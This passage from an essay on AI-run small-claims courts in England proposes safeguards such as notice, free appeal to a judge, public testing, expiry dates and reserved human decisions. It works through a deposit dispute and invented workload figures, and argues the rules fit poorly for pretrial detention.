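A right to appeal doesn't protect people who don't know about it or can't afford to use it. It also doesn't protect them if the judge starts from the machine's answer and looks for reasons to agree, so the judge should reach her own decision before she sees the machine's.

### Public tests and expiry dates

Publishing the model's instructions, version history and test results would make the model less opaque and harder to change in secret. Independent testers would check each new version before the court used it, so the court would often use an older model than the public. Some suppliers would charge more for this openness, and others would refuse to bid.

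If the model were public, litigants could run it at home. This could help a landlord see that he was going to lose and should settle. But he could also run 100 versions of his statement through the model and file the one that scored best. Testers should check whether the model can be gamed this way, and keep their test cases secret so that the supplier can't train the model on them.

Somebody also has to choose the tests. Kieslich and colleagues point out that EU law leaves risk assessment mainly to the companies that make AI systems and does not require them to consult the people affected. A company's own test might measure how often the system agrees with past rulings but not whether tenants can understand its questions. Tenants and landlords should have a say in what counts as a mistake.

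An expiry date protects later voters. The court's powers would end after, say, four years unless Parliament voted to renew them, and the country would keep enough judges to take the cases back.

England's experience with electronic filing shows how easily a time limit can fail. In 2015 the courts introduced temporary rules for a new filing system as a pilot, which lasted almost ten years. Lord Justice Birss has described the rules as "drafted in a hurry". According to Briggs, the courts extended them as the system spread, and nobody corrected the drafting errors until 2025. An AI court's authority should therefore end automatically on a set date, and officials shouldn't be able to extend it themselves. The court could also switch off the AI for two weeks every year to test whether human judges can still do the work.

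### A small claim from notice to appeal

Suppose Parliament sets up an AI court for disputes under £5,000 and applies all five rules to it. Maya claims her former landlord owes her a £900 deposit.

1. Notice. The court writes to both sides, by post as well as email. The letter explains that an AI system will make the first ruling and that either of them can have a judge instead for the same fee and with the same wait. If the landlord doesn't answer, the case goes to a judge, who checks that the letter reached him. Silence doesn't count as consent.
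2. Evidence. Maya and the landlord upload their documents, and each sees what the other has sent. The system asks them questions and gives them a week to reply. If the case depends on which of them is lying, it goes to a judge.
3. Ruling. The system awards Maya £600 and lets the landlord keep £300 for a stained carpet. It cites the clause in her lease and the photograph it relied on, and it explains what evidence would have changed the result.
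4. Time to think. The ruling takes effect after 28 days unless someone appeals. Vos observes that people may need days or months to accept a conclusion that a machine reached in seconds, so a three-day deadline would be too short.
5. Appeal. Maya appeals without paying a fee. The judge hears both sides, notices the stain in a photograph from the day Maya moved in, and awards her the full £900.
6. Correction. The court checks whether the system has overlooked move-in photographs in other cases. If it has, the court reopens those cases, even if the tenants never appealed.

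Under this arrangement, the AI makes a default ruling, but nobody has to obey it until they have had a chance to argue their case to a person.

### How much of the time saved survives?

Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that a freelancer's £7,000 claim went to a three-hour trial in Wandsworth, with several witnesses and a counterclaim. Many small claims are simpler. If an average contested claim takes a judge three hours, including reading the papers and writing the decision, 10,000 claims take 30,000 hours.

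If the machine made the first ruling in all 10,000 and 15% of those rulings led to an appeal, judges would hear 1,500 appeals. These would include many of the harder cases, so suppose each takes four hours:

1,500 × 4 = 6,000 hours.

The court would save 24,000 hours, or 80%, but that figure leaves out the other rules. Suppose 2,000 claims go straight to a judge, because one side prefers it or because someone may be lying. The machine decides the other 8,000, and 15% of those, or 1,200, lead to an appeal. Judges also re-examine a random sample of 400 rulings that nobody appealed.

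| Work for judges | Cases | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that go straight to a judge | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Fresh appeals | 1,200 | 4 | 4,800 |
| Audit of other rulings | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 12,000 |

The court now saves 18,000 hours, or 60%. If the appeal rate were 40% instead of 15%, it would save a third. The saving would disappear at an appeal rate of about 71%.

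These figures are invented, and they include only judges' time, not the cost of the software or the testers. They are also based on a constant number of claims, which is probably unrealistic. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small claims from people who use AI to write them. At 1.2 hours of judges' time per claim, the original 30,000 hours would cover 25,000 claims. If that many arrived, the court would save no time, but 15,000 more people would get a ruling.

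Under the expiry rule, the public would get most of the remaining saving as shorter queues for other cases rather than lower spending. If a judge spends 1,000 hours a year on cases, the court needed 30 judges before and needs 12 now. If the government dismissed the other 18, it couldn't close the AI court without creating a backlog. It could instead move them to family or housing cases and recall them if necessary.

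### Do the appeals make the rulings better?

Suppose the machine gets 400 of its 8,000 rulings wrong (5%), and 200 of those are among the 1,200 that are appealed. The other 1,000 appeals are against correct rulings. If judges are right 90% of the time, they will fix 180 mistakes and wrongly reverse 100 correct rulings. The court's 4,800 hours of work therefore reduce the number of wrong rulings by 80, from 400 to 320.

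If judges are right 90% of the time, appeals improve accuracy only when more than 10% of the appealed rulings are wrong. If people appealed at random, only 5% of those rulings would be wrong, and appeals would introduce more errors than they corrected. This calculation illustrates Huq's worry. Judges may do better than 90% when they have four hours and both parties present, but someone who cares only about results could still find that the appeals aren't worthwhile.

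A proceduralist would want to keep them anyway, because they are where Maya can make someone answer her arguments. Whether 60 hours of a judge's time is too much for each mistake corrected depends largely on whether making someone answer her has value apart from correcting mistakes.

### Why these rules are not enough for pretrial detention

Now suppose the AI court decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. The same five rules protect him much less well.

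Consent means little when a person is being held in a police cell. If he can have an AI hearing tonight but can't see a judge until tomorrow, he has to spend the night in jail if he asks for the judge.

The appeal may come too late for someone wrongly jailed, because nobody can give back the time, whereas Maya's landlord can still pay her another £300. If the machine wrongly jailed 100 people and each appeal took three days, they would spend a total of 300 days in jail even if every appeal succeeded. The court can't suspend a detention order during the appeal, as it suspended the ruling for Maya, because that would mean releasing the defendant, and whether to release him is the question in dispute.

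Tests are also less informative, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Newspapers may report a mistaken release, so officials who adjust the system after each public failure will tend to make it jail more people.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by three factors: how much they consider the individual, how uncertain they are, and how much harm they can do. Using them to decide whether to detain a defendant is worrying on all three. A defendant may have the same record as people who fled, but have just started caring for his sick mother, which gives him a reason to stay. The system may have no data on this, and if it wrongly predicts that he will flee, he loses his liberty.

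So the rules must rely mainly on the list of forbidden decisions, and a judge must make those decisions from the start. Huq might object, since bail depends on predictions and courts have plenty of data on past defendants. By his standards, bail suits a machine better than a quarrel over a carpet does. But he also excludes moral judgments, and a prediction can't settle how much risk justifies jailing a person who hasn't been convicted. A program could at most estimate the risk, and the judge would still have to decide what to do about it.

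A compromise would let the machine release defendants but never detain them. Those it released would go home at once, and everyone else would see a judge. This could spare many people a night in jail. But the judge would know that the machine had not released the defendants in front of her, and she might treat that as evidence against them.

### Do the rules give up too much?

A supporter of AI courts could say that these rules keep AI away from the cases where it would do the most good. They let AI save 60% of judges' time in deposit disputes but do little for a defendant who has waited two years for a Crown Court trial. They also let judges overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions from the government. If that happens, a rule that reserves cases for human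 judges will look like a way to protect them from competition.

The objection is right about the drawback, and it would become stronger if a machine did better than judges in blind tests on real disputes, but none has yet. The rules also still allow courts to use AI to transcribe hearings, find precedents or organise evidence in serious cases, which might shorten the wait without transferring any authority to AI.

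The case for relaxing some rules is stronger where people have no realistic chance of seeing a judge. A country with two judges for every 100,000 people can't promise everyone a human alternative with no extra wait. For small debts, it might reasonably accept a slower appeal to a human. It would have less excuse for relaxing the rule on prison, since a person can be released if no court has time to try them.

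### Do they make a gradual transfer look acceptable?

Opponents could object that the safeguards are dangerous because they reassure people. The court might start with claims under £5,000. After four quiet years, Parliament might renew it and raise the limit to £25,000. If nearly everyone clicks "agree" by then, keeping judges as an alternative will seem wasteful, and the government might not replace those who retire. Each step looks small, and at each one ministers can point to the right of appeal. Green makes a similar complaint about policies that require human oversight.

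Vos wants red lines set before the economic advantages of AI alone settle the question. One way is to write the warning signs into the law that creates the court. That law could stop new cases from going to the machine if the number of available judges fell below a fixed minimum, the wait for a judge became longer than the wait for the machine, or audits found more mistakes while appeals fell. Raising the £5,000 limit would need a new law and new tests.

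A later parliament could repeal all of these rules, so some of the opponent's worry remains. It applies to human courts too, since a parliament can abolish appeals to judges or cut legal aid until nobody can use them. Human judges can object in public when this happens, but an AI court would not, so the judges kept in reserve would have to be independent enough to do so.
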